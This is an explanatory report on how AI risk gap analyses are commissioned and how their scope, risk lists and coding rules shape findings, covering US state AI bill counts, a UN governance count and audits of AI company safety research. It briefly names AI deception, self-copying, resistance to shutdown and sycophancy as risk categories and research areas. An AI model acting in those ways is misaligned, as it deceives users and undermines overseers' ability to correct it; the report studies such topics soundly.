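# Who commissions AI risk gap analyses and how their aims shape the findings

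## What an AI risk gap analysis is and who pays for one

An AI risk gap analysis, also called a coverage audit, compares a list of risks from artificial intelligence with existing laws, standards or company practices to find which risks are not covered. The risks range from familiar harms, such as discrimination by hiring software, to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Ministers and regulators use these studies to help decide whether AI needs new rules, and companies and campaigners publish their own to influence that decision.

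The commissioner of a gap analysis is the body that orders, pays for or publishes it, and sometimes also carries it out. Commissioners often held a position on AI regulation before the study began, which doesn't make their findings wrong. A gap analysis involves a series of choices that each have more than one defensible answer, and a commissioner's interests can influence any of them.

The word "gap" has several uses. Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution* reviews the academic literature and identifies fifty regulatory gaps that AI has opened or may open in the United States. They fall into four types: problems that no rule foresaw, rules that AI makes obsolete, rules that reach too far or not far enough, and rules whose application is uncertain. Only six of the fifty (12 percent) were new problems that compelled the government to write or adapt regulation, so someone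 citing the review could accurately report either fifty gaps or six, depending on the definition.

### How the steps work

A gap analysis begins with a scope, which sets the documents, laws, companies, places and dates it will examine. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 US federal documents, last active between January 2020 and January 2026, from AGORA, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's archive of AI policy. The documents include proposals as well as enacted measures, and all are laws, orders, standards or policies specifically about AI. The archive mostly leaves out general law that applies to AI but wasn't written with AI in mind, such as discrimination statutes, product liability law and banking rules.

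The next part is the taxonomy, or list of risk categories. Hung and colleagues used one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 24 categories, including privacy, fraud, cyberattacks, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems.

A coding rule then defines what counts as covering a risk. A loose rule requires only that the document name the risk, while a strict one might require a legal duty. The federal study uses a three-point scale: no mention, a brief mention without any measures, and "good coverage", which requires explicit measures with clear procedures, usually a paragraph or more. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the scoring. The result depends heavily on which point of the scale is used. Of the 684 documents, 332 (49 percent) mention security weaknesses in AI systems, but only 73 (11 percent) reach good coverage.

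Neither figure amounts to a gap until someone sets a benchmark for how much coverage would be enough. Hung and colleagues took theirs from a survey in which 272 experts rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk. They rescaled each rating *v* to run from 0 to 1, using (*v* − 1)/4, and calculated the mismatch by subtracting the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, experts gave finance a 5 for fraud and scams, which becomes 1, and 20 percent of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so the mismatch is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. It would fall to zero only if every federal document on fraud mentioned finance, which nobody expects. Hung and colleagues concede that the scores are positive for most pairs of risk and sector "by construction" and ask readers to treat them as a ranking of sectors, not as the size of a gap.

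A gap analysis can also leave its benchmark unstated. *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026), by the contractor o-x.ai, reviews standards for AI tools that give legal help directly to consumers. About a third of the documents cover data protection, and about a third mention identifying vulnerable users. The contractor rated data protection well served and vulnerability the weakest area of all, because data protection is backed by a binding law, the UK GDPR, while only about a tenth of the documents give substantive guidance on vulnerable users. The ratings depended on a judgement about quality, since the two themes appear in about the same number of documents.

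The last step is to choose a remedy, which the earlier steps don't determine. An uncovered risk might call for a new statute, guidance on an existing one, more money to enforce it, a technical standard, or nothing yet. Hung and colleagues ask only for further investigation, since general law may already deal with risks that the AI-specific documents they studied neglect.

### An invented example with ten documents

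Suppose a country has six AI-specific documents and four general laws, and an analyst wants to know whether discrimination or loss of control is the bigger gap. Two of the AI-specific documents name discrimination, and one of those two imposes binding duties about it, as do three of the general laws. Three of the AI-specific documents name loss of control, but none of the ten documents imposes a binding duty about it.

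Two analysts can find different gaps in the same set of documents without either making an arithmetic mistake. One counts mentions in the six AI-specific documents. Two mention discrimination (33 percent) and three mention loss of control (50 percent), so this analyst concludes that discrimination is the gap. The other counts binding duties in all ten documents. Four contain binding duties on discrimination (40 percent) and none contain any on loss of control, so this analyst concludes that loss of control is the gap.

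The two analysts use different scopes and different coding rules, and either difference alone would have reversed the answer. This assumes, for the combinations neither analyst used, that the three general laws with duties also name discrimination and that no general law names loss of control.

| What the analyst counts | Discrimination | Loss of control | The bigger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions, six AI-specific documents | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | Discrimination |
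| Binding duties, six AI-specific documents | 1 of 6 (17%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | Loss of control |
| Mentions, all ten documents | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | Loss of control |
| Binding duties, all ten documents | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | Loss of control |

Whether a risk passes also depends on the benchmark. Discrimination fails in the bottom row, along with loss of control, if half of all documents must contain binding duties, but it passes easily if one good statute is enough. The second benchmark seems closer to how law works, since a single ban on discriminatory hiring binds every employer it covers, and repeating it in nine more documents would add little.

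The choice of taxonomy can change a gap analysis's headline figure even when the documents stay the same. If a list has four risk categories and the documents give some coverage to three of them, 25 percent of the list is uncovered. If the empty category is split into three narrower ones, such as deception, self-copying and resistance to shutdown, three of six categories are empty and the figure rises to 50 percent. If the empty category is instead merged with a covered one, the figure falls to zero.

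Hung and colleagues also had an empty category. None of the 684 documents mentions the welfare of AI systems, which raised every sector's mismatch score. When they recalculated without that category, the scores changed but the order of the sectors hardly did, and finance still had the widest mismatch between vulnerability and mentions. A change in the taxonomy can therefore alter percentages while leaving a ranking nearly the same.

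### Who commissions gap analyses

Governments and regulators mostly want to know whether their existing powers are enough. In the UK, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pressed ministers on whether existing regulators had the capacity to deal with AI. It called for a regulatory gap analysis in August 2023, and the government agreed to one in February 2024. Public money usually funds such work, and a contractor may carry it out.

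The Legal Services Board (2026), the oversight regulator for legal services in England and Wales, commissioned the review of legal tools, explaining that very little research existed on whether people who take legal problems to an AI tool are adequately protected. The Board helped the contractor, o-x.ai, to frame the scope, identify the priority issues and interpret the findings. o-x.ai examined 234 documents from 70 organisations, coded them against 17 themes, and reported that coverage "thins considerably" when only AI-specific provisions are counted. It also described a "gatekeeper gap", in which legal regulation protects a client whose solicitor uses AI but not a person who puts the same question directly to the AI. Legal regulators have no power over unregulated companies that sell such tools, so this gap lies just outside the Board's own remit. The finding accurately reflects the Legal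 Services Act 2007, under which regulators oversee professionals and firms rather than products, though a sceptic could call it convenient for a regulator.

Industry associations tend to want fewer new rules, or a single national set in place of many. ACT | The App Association is a US group that represents app developers. Apple supplies more than half of its funding but is not a member, according to a 2022 Bloomberg report cited by Apple World Today. ACT confirmed the share and said it was not beholden to the company. In its policy principles, ACT (2023) argued that Congress should understand how current law applies to AI before creating "sweeping new authorities". Two years later, ACT began to map those laws in an outline titled *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications*. It reviews civil rights, consumer, privacy, safety, labour and liability law there and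 concludes that AI is "generally within the scope" of existing frameworks. It also lists potential gaps, including models whose workings no one can interpret and training data of unknown origin, and proposes technical standards for them.

This analysis has nearly the opposite scope to the one Hung and colleagues used. It includes general law and counts any law that reaches the conduct, whether or not the law mentions AI. Those two choices make it hard to find a category that no law covers, though they don't determine the remedy. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also starts from existing laws, but it wants officials to use them more against AI risks, especially while Congress does not act.

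Think tanks depend largely on grants and want their research to change policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London gets its main funding from the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, according to the institute's *Our funders*. The MacArthur Foundation added $500,000 over two years from 2023. In late 2025 the institute and the law firm AWO published a test of UK law on AI assistants. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes the four scenarios the institute wrote for the test, including a "wellbeing" assistant that misses the signs of a user's worsening mental health and a companion that gradually draws its user towards intolerant politics. The lawyers then looked for ways the injured person could get redress and found significant gaps in all four scenarios.

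The institute chose the scenarios because they were realistic and involved either vulnerable users or effects on society. The wellbeing assistant may fall outside UK medical device rules, which apply only to products intended for a medical purpose. Four cases of this kind are good evidence that gaps exist, but they don't reliably show how common gaps are. The law firm Wiggin reported that the institute planned to develop concrete proposals next.

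UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, assesses countries against its own Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021 and asked for a tool to go with it. That tool, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), is a long questionnaire for finding a country's "strengths and gaps". Its first question is whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation. The answers help UNESCO decide what support to offer each country, so finding a gap also identifies work for UNESCO.

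An independent consultant or research organisation carries out each assessment with a national team that includes UNESCO staff, and the funding may come from other organisations. The European Commission funded Georgia's assessment, UNESCO was the client and PMCG, a consultancy, did the work, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Country Report for Georgia and Ukraine*. EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025) states that the EU also funded Egypt's assessment. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private foundation, supported India's, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*.

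Advocacy groups have a declared cause, and their donors usually share it. According to InnovationAus' *Gap analysis shows existing laws ‘inadequate’ for AI age*, an Australian group surveyed dozens of experts on the risks of general-purpose AI and concluded that existing regulation was "inadequate". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. It also collaborated, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*, on the MIT database of risks, which university researchers now use as a benchmark.

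University groups want publishable results and tools that others will use. The federal study reuses scores from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which classifies more than 1,000 documents. Three of the study's authors, including the first two, list their affiliation as MARS, a programme that the Cambridge AI Safety Hub coordinates. Programmes like this are one of the main ways into the field, which is growing fast. At LawAI, a legal research institute, the core team grew from 20 to 28 people in a year and applications to the research fellowship rose more than ninefold, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

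### Four selection effects

Even if everyone who writes a gap analysis is honest, selection effects could make the published findings lean one way. Selection effects are patterns that come from how people chose the studies, authors, methods or results.

A commissioner's aims first affect the choice of what to study. The UN Development Programme had completed 26 national AI assessments by the time it published *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), and the countries in that report reflect government demand and the agency's own priorities. They are unlikely to include a country whose government has no interest in AI policy or would rather not have outsiders examine it. Topics are selected in a similar way, because few organizations will pay to examine a field they believe is in good order. A Harvard research group wrote in the Safra Center for Ethics' *The State of Global AI Regulation* that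 the gap between existing laws and what decision-makers need "both motivates and necessitates our research". That is a good reason to do research, but it also means the group believed in the gap at the outset.

Hiring also affects the findings, even when no one tells the analysts what to conclude. A person who applies to an AI safety programme probably already thinks that present safeguards fall short, and a policy lawyer at a trade association probably doesn't. Each will make hundreds of small judgements, such as whether a passing reference to "robust systems" counts as covering loss of control.

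The choice of method can also shape the findings. A team may try several scopes and coding rules and keep the one that gives a clear result, and readers seldom see the others. Convenience also influences the choice, because an archive of AI-specific documents is ready to download, while general law has to be found statute by statute. Hung and colleagues published two reruns of their analysis, one without AI welfare and one with a different setting in their formula, and neither changed the main ranking. They left the change most likely to matter, adding general law, to future research. They note that finance and health care, which had the widest mismatches after accounting for depth of coverage, also have a great deal of general regulation.

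Finally, a gap analysis's findings can be misreported, summarized selectively or cited before the analysis is complete. MIT researchers found that the average published framework of AI risks mentions 34 percent of the categories on their list. FM magazine reported that companies on average overlook nearly two-thirds of the risks, but a framework is a document that classifies risks, and its omissions don't measure what any company does. In the Legal Services Board's study, the contractor classed 58 percent of the documents as guidance and reported that it could not establish whether 68 percent were binding. The Board's public summary described the 58 percent as "non-binding guidance with no enforcement mechanisms" and omitted the 68 percent figure. Before its map was complete, ACT (2026) cited the project in a letter to a Senate subcommittee as "demonstrating that AI systems are already subject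 to extensive legal accountability" and asked for federal law to override conflicting state rules on AI.

Slanting is deliberate when a commissioner knows that a defensible alternative method would give a different answer, picks a method for the answer it gives, and doesn't mention the alternative. Nothing in these studies proves that anyone did this. An honest choice can follow the commissioner's interests just as closely, and the finished tables could look the same. ACT's members have to obey consumer and discrimination law today, so a map of those laws is useful to them, and an institute that worries about people harmed by chatbots will naturally write scenarios about them.

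ACT wanted existing law examined first, and feared sweeping new powers, two years before it drew up its outline. In the outline, it also set the remedy in advance by saying the research would lay the groundwork for a national framework that avoids differing state rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported "significant gaps" in UK law and called for clearer rights and new institutions in *Regulating AI in the UK* in July 2023, more than two years before the AWO analysis came out. Neither body, then, first formed its general position because of the study in question. Both may still be right. How much of ACT's budget comes from Apple, for example, has no bearing on whether US civil rights law covers an employer whose software screens out applicants by race.

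## Counts of laws and agreements used to show too much or too little regulation

The simplest gap analysis is a count of documents. It needs no list of risks, and it can include any document that has something to do with AI. Opponents of state regulation in the United States have used a count of bills to argue that there is too much AI law, while a United Nations advisory body used a count of countries to argue that there is too little international governance. Both counts are arithmetically correct, but they depend heavily on what they include.

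### Where the thousand bills came from

In 2025 several trackers each found more than 1,000 AI bills in US state legislatures. MultiState, a firm that follows legislation for hundreds of clients, counted 1,136, and a database at Vanderbilt University held 1,065 by 11 August. According to MultiState's note on its method, its "AI-related" list combines the bills it tracks for its clients, who each have their own reasons for watching a bill. This helps explain the high count, because the list includes much more than bills that would regulate AI companies.

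In mid-2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to insert a moratorium on state AI laws into a federal budget bill. Supporters cited the count of a thousand bills as a sign that companies would soon face fifty conflicting sets of rules. The law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote that the "thousand-bill milestone" reflected "not coordination but chaos". The Senate voted the moratorium down 99–1, as Andy Jung recounts in the Washington Legal Foundation's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Preemption means that federal law overrides state law.

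People continued to cite bill totals after the vote. In March 2026 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, cited 1,200 state bills for that year and complained of fifty states going in fifty directions. The same month, the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, reported over 800 bills so far in 44 states and the District of Columbia in *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). It objected that the lawmakers had had little chance to study the costs and benefits. On 1 December 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade group for technology firms, reported that nearly every state with an active session had introduced AI legislation and called for "a consistent national approach".

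### Three recounts

While Congress was still debating the moratorium, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* (2025). Adler found that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI. Of the rest, roughly 90 percent imposed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. About 80 percent of proposed state bills never become law. Out of 1,000 bills, then, about 600 would be about AI and 60 would set specific requirements for developers. If those 60 passed at the usual rate, 12 would become law. Adler himself estimated that at most 40 or so proposed bills a year matter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and that the vast majority of those will fail.

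Adler wanted to show that the big number was misleading, and the coding rule suits that aim because it counts only duties on developers. CCIA's complaint also covers companies that deploy AI, such as an insurer that uses it to decide claims, and these companies have compliance costs too. Adler's figure of 40 therefore covers a narrower set of rules than the trade groups were complaining about.

The Consumer Federation of America, a consumer advocacy group, published its recount, *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), before a House hearing on whether AI needed a national strategy. The paper argued against "opponents of meaningful regulation". It found that governors had signed 219 of the 1,065 bills in the Vanderbilt database, or 21 percent. It also found that 6 of the 56 bills in a tracker from the International Association of Privacy Professionals had passed. That tracker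 lists only bills that regulate private organisations and apply generally.

Winters and Weiland also answered the fear that large Democratic states would write the rules for everyone. States that Donald Trump won in 2024 had 42 percent of the active bills but 62 percent of the signed ones. By their figures, those states passed about 30 percent of their AI bills, while other states passed 13 percent. But the data stop on 11 August, when California's legislature was still in session, so they omit SB 53, which California's governor signed at the end of September. That law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety protocols and was among those that advocates of preemption disliked most.

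Their weakest argument is that AI bills made up only 0.4 percent of the nearly 250,000 bills states consider in a year. A small share of all legislation can still be a heavy burden on one industry.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, joined the dispute in April 2026 with *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), which reports two 12 percent figures that are easy to confuse. In 2025, states enacted 136 (12 percent) of MultiState's 1,136 bills, and only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. Separately, Hayden examined 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found rules specific to developers or deployers in 33 of them (also 12 percent), from 12 states.

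The second figure also depends on scope, because Hayden's 276 laws include 43 with budget items, such as money for wildfire forecasting and for AI at Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles. Including them makes the regulated share look smaller, just as a wide scope made the number of bills look larger. But the share rises only to 14 percent without the 43 (assuming none of the 33 is among them). The coding rule matters more, because Hayden also places 69 laws from 28 states under consumer protection and describes most of them as regulating certain AI products or uses. Someone who counted those as regulation of AI would report more than twice as many laws and states.

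Hayden's aim differs from the other two recounts'. In the memo, Hayden disputes the White House's picture of a "patchwork" but accepts that Congress may override state law if the wording is narrow and lets states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Hayden treats the laws already passed as a template for a federal one.

Other counts have different scopes. Virginia Commonwealth University's count goes back to 2019, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University included bills in Congress and bills on automated decision systems (ACLU, 2026).

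| Who counted | What they counted | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, cited by Hayden | "AI-related" state bills, 2025 | 1,136 | 136 |
| Vanderbilt, cited by Winters and Weiland | State AI bills active in 2025, to 11 August | 1,065 | 219 |
| Privacy professionals' tracker, cited by Winters and Weiland | General rules for private organisations, to July 2025 | 56 | 6 |
| VCU | State AI bills, 2019 to 2024 | Nearly 900 | 142 |
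| ACLU and Brown | State and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, 2023 to mid-April 2025 | 1,804 | – |

Even the two widest counts for 2025, by MultiState and Vanderbilt, disagree on the number of AI laws. They found similar numbers of bills, but Vanderbilt recorded 83 more laws even though its count stopped in August. MultiState and Vanderbilt evidently define "AI law" differently.

The best evidence that the count of a thousand bills overstates the regulatory burden comes from Dean Ball, a former White House technology official who shares the aim of those who cite it and has drafted a proposal for federal preemption. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), Ball called the vast majority of the 2025 bills harmless, since many created study committees or punished people who distribute AI-generated child pornography. The Consumer Federation of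 America agrees that the count overstates the burden, which makes the point fairly secure.

### What the large number gets right

Bills can still be a useful warning of laws to come. California and New York enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025. In 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed similar laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). A company that looked only at enacted laws in 2025 would have underestimated how many states would soon pass them.

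A few broad state laws can also bind the whole country in practice. A developer that trains one model for every customer can't easily make another for Illinois, where legislators in 2026 passed a requirement for independent audits of certain large frontier developers. One such law probably burdens the company more than a hundred study committees do. Counts of enacted laws hide this difference as much as counts of bills do, because both give every document the same weight.

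Hayden's own footnotes support part of the trade groups' complaint. Bills define "high risk" AI differently, and enforcement varies. New Hampshire's attorney general can sue under that state's law, a Utah agency can fine businesses that fail to disclose their use of AI, and California lets people harmed by a companion chatbot sue. Hayden is right that these laws share concerns about safety and transparency, but companies have to comply with each law's definitions and duties, which can still differ.

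The broadest laws, however, have fared badly. Colorado's 2024 act required both developers and deployers to guard against discrimination by AI systems, with impact assessments and public reports. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined the case, and the court blocked enforcement. By July Colorado had repealed the act. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that governors elsewhere vetoed or derailed other wide-ranging bills, and that legislators then proposed more targeted ones. Forecasts of future burdens based on introduced bills therefore have to account for the fact that the most burdensome bills are the most likely to fail or be narrowed.

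Adler asked critics of state regulation to identify contradictions between the laws directly, instead of implying them with a total. That would be a better study than any of these counts. CCIA's announcement describes varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards, but it doesn't name two laws that a company cannot both obey. (Overlapping duties can cost money without contradicting each other, so the study would have to price them as well.)

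The right count also depends on the remedy. A moratorium on all state AI laws would have covered many of the harmless ones. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would override only state rules aimed at AI model development, for three years, and would leave general law and rules on AI use in place. The relevant count for that proposal is much closer to Adler's 40 than to 1,000.

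### The federal list of "onerous" laws

In December 2025 President Trump commissioned a review of state AI laws. The executive order in the Federal Register (2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation that "identifies onerous laws" in conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. At a minimum, the department had to name laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that may force companies to make unconstitutional disclosures. It could also choose to list laws that promote innovation. The order did not require the department to consider what harms the state laws prevent, or what would go unregulated without them.

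This mandate determined the kind of finding before the work began. The order's opening section had already declared that excessive state regulation hinders American AI companies, citing Colorado's act as the example. If the Commerce Department had found no onerous laws, it would have contradicted the president who ordered the review. The department kept some discretion over which laws to list and how many. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) compared the order with a leaked draft that had criticised California's SB 53 by name. The final text dropped that passage, so Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, lowered the estimated chance of SB 53 being a target from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

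This list would trigger several federal actions, whereas most gap analyses only inform a decision. States with listed laws would lose access to some federal broadband programme funding, from a pool of about $21 billion. A Justice Department task force could sue them, and other agencies would consider withholding grants. The Federal Communications Commission would have 90 days from publication to start considering a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so it relies largely on these threats. Bullock thought the money had the most potential to change what states do, and that poorer rural states would find it harder to refuse than California or New York.

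Members of Congress also wrote to the department as it began its work. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, they repeated the order's warning about a patchwork of state rules and added that general laws "already protect consumers from many AI risks". Industry maps of existing law rest on the same premise.

A list of burdens would be poor evidence on whether state AI laws do more harm than good, because the order did not require information about their benefits. A government may still reasonably ask for such a list, much as a consumer group may ask for a list of harms.

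The department appears to have missed the evaluation's deadline of 11 March 2026. In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* found that the department had neither completed nor publicly announced the evaluation, and the department did not respond to a request for comment. On 22 June, Jung wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation that the department had still not published it, which left the Federal Communications Commission unable to start its part. Some websites had reported, apparently wrongly, that the evaluation came out on 11 March. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) named the laws on the list, including Colorado's act and SB 53, and Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) also announced the evaluation's release. Earlier coverage had given 11 March as the expected date, and the websites may have mistaken it for the actual release date.

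The evaluation still appears to be unpublished in early December 2026, almost nine months late, though Jung's article is the latest direct report. In late September, Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that the department had also not released the related notice tying broadband money to state AI laws. The administration has kept using the order's original example, Colorado's act. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a federal proposal in July that singled out the act after the state had repealed it.

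### The 118 countries outside seven initiatives

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence used a count to argue for more governance. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed its 39 members in October 2023 and asked them for recommendations on the international governance of AI, so this mandate also made a call for more governance likely. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were party to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them.

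The body left out regional initiatives and chose seven that cross regions: the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the G20's AI principles, a G7 ministers' statement, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits, and the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention. It did not count a country as taking part just because the European Union or the African Union did.

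That list partly determines the result. Only seven countries belong to the G7, so no more than seven could have been party to all the initiatives. Adding an initiative can only lower the figure of 118 or leave it unchanged. The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations both issued AI documents in 2024, and counting those would have brought in dozens of countries. Counting UN instruments would have reduced the figure almost to zero, since nearly every country had adopted UNESCO's Recommendation, which is non-binding like most of the seven initiatives.

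The body had a fair reason to leave UN instruments out of its count, since it wanted to know which countries are absent when governments negotiate outside the UN. The count is good evidence that most countries had no seat in the forums where the richest ones were setting terms for AI. It doesn't show that 118 countries lack rules on AI, or that those countries would be better protected if they had signed a summit declaration.

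In addition to the count, the advisory body justified its proposals by arguing that AI's effects and supply chains cross borders, that existing efforts are poorly coordinated, and that few of them lead to action. It thought the UN, with its nearly universal membership, could give excluded countries a voice. It proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build countries' skills, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It considered a full international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. A sceptic could accept the figure of 118 and still prefer to open the existing forums to more members, which would include the excluded countries without creating new UN bodies.

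The United States has objected more to the proposed remedy than to the count of agreements. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

By then the General Assembly had acted on the first two proposals. In August 2025 it created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every UN member state, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Guterres had already turned the office of his technology envoy into an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which does some of what the advisory body wanted an AI office to do. The August resolution did not create the global fund or the data framework.

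## Studies that code documents and research papers against a list of risks

In a coding study, a person or a language model reads each document and records which risks it deals with, so the analyst can report gaps in particular categories, which a count of bills or agreements can't show. The reported gaps depend on the list of categories as much as on the documents. For example, two research groups examined overlapping sets of papers from AI companies in 2024 and 2025. They largely agreed on what the companies were studying but reported different gaps.

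### Two audits of what AI companies publish

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank concerned with risks from advanced AI, published the earlier audit, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, in September 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. They drew up eleven categories from existing agendas and surveys of AI safety research, including one from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They then put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

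Of the 80 papers, 69 fell into four categories. The largest was research on using human feedback to train models, with 31 papers. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, had 19. Robustness to unusual inputs had 10, and tests for dangerous properties had 9.

Delaney and colleagues identified gaps by considering both how few papers each category had and whether companies were likely to do more of that research. To judge the latter, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Three areas had few or no papers and, in their view, poor prospects. Research on model organisms of misalignment (one paper) involves deliberately building a model with a dangerous trait, such as deception, to study it. Multi-agent safety (no papers) concerns interactions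 between AI systems, and safety by design (two papers) looks for new kinds of AI whose safety would be easier to prove.

Delaney and colleagues chose their list of neglected areas by predicting what companies would work on as well as by counting papers. They left out research on controlling untrusted AI systems, even though it had no papers, because they expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. They likewise left out unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, which had two papers.

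That definition suits the audit's purpose, which was to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. The three areas could still have had funders other than companies. Delaney and colleagues noted that a British government agency had already committed £59 million to one branch of safety by design.

The audit found no company papers on multi-agent safety partly because of its search method. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and its researchers had helped to build Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents. Papers from this work fell outside the sample for reasons such as a first author from outside the company or a title without the right keywords. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that the result understated the companies' work. They had also replaced an earlier version of the audit after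 finding that faulty code had dropped relevant papers. Both problems led to undercounts of company research, which tend to make gaps look larger, but IAPS disclosed both and published its list of papers for others to check.

IAPS also left out research on monitoring and correcting AI systems that companies have already released, as well as work on the wider social setting. It covered only the development of AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents.

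The AI Disclosures Project, based at the Social Science Research Council, a US non-profit, focused its own audit on deployment. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argued that an AI product may behave differently in use than in the laboratory because its behaviour depends on the prompts, the surrounding software and the commercial setting. They reused the IAPS data on Anthropic and OpenAI, but not on DeepMind, and added papers from OpenAlex, an open research database. Their sample covered Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and six US universities from January 2020 to March 2025.

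A study of 9,439 papers on generative AI used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. It found that companies increasingly concentrated on testing and alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend, and that most of this work took place before release. The study then searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with eight areas of real-world risk: medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation, behaviour such as persuasion, accuracy, disclosure and copyright. Only 4 percent of corporate papers and 6 percent of academic ones matched.

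These are percentages of all the generative AI papers, not of the 1,178 about safety. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers among institutions, which gave them 67 matching papers out of 1,527 corporate ones and 217 out of 3,578 academic ones. Many papers in the larger totals are about making models work better, not about risk.

The study's figures allow a rough recalculation, because it reports what share of the matching papers in each area counted as safety research, from 18 percent in finance to 94 percent in copyright. If those shares apply to the adjusted counts, about 114 of the 693 safety papers, or 16 percent, deal with the eight areas. For companies and universities together, the eight areas' share of all generative AI papers was just under 6 percent, so using safety papers as the denominator nearly triples it. Sixteen percent may still be too little, but it is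 less striking than 4 percent.

The search terms also cause errors in both directions. The medical terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", which would miss a paper about AI diagnosis that mentioned only doctors and patients. The finance terms were "finance" and "financial", which would catch a paper that merely mentioned financial cost. Nobody can tell from the totals which kind of error is more common.

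Strauss and colleagues also assigned each paper only one main category. They often put papers on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter or agree with users, under alignment, even though their definition of post-deployment risk included sycophancy. They noticed this and counted such behavioural papers separately, finding 6 from companies and 16 from universities. They also had the testing papers re-examined by two language models, which classified between 15 and 35 percent as dealing substantially with deployed systems. Some deployment research was therefore counted in categories that they described as mainly pre-deployment.

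| | IAPS | AI Disclosures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 80 papers from three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | 1,178 safety papers from five companies and six universities, 2020 to early 2025 |
| Meaning of safety research | Technical work on developing AI unlikely to cause large-scale harm | Technical and policy work before and after release |
| Taxonomy | Eleven categories from safety research agendas | Eight categories of its own, plus keyword searches for eight risk areas |
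| Coding | People chose one category per paper and used a language model as a check | A language model chose one category per paper |
| Funders named in acknowledgements | None | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Omidyar Network, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
| Main gaps | Model organisms, multi-agent safety, safety by design | Risks in deployed products |
| Recommendation | Governments, charities or academics may need to support the neglected areas | Companies should give outside researchers access to data on deployed systems |

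### Which differences come from definitions

The IAPS audit could not have found the deployment gap, because IAPS excluded deployment before counting. Two of the three IAPS gaps would have been equally hard to find with the AI Disclosures Project's list. The project put research on deceptive models under alignment, its fastest-growing category along with testing, and had no separate category for safety by design. Neglect of either topic would therefore be hidden by work on more popular topics in the same category.

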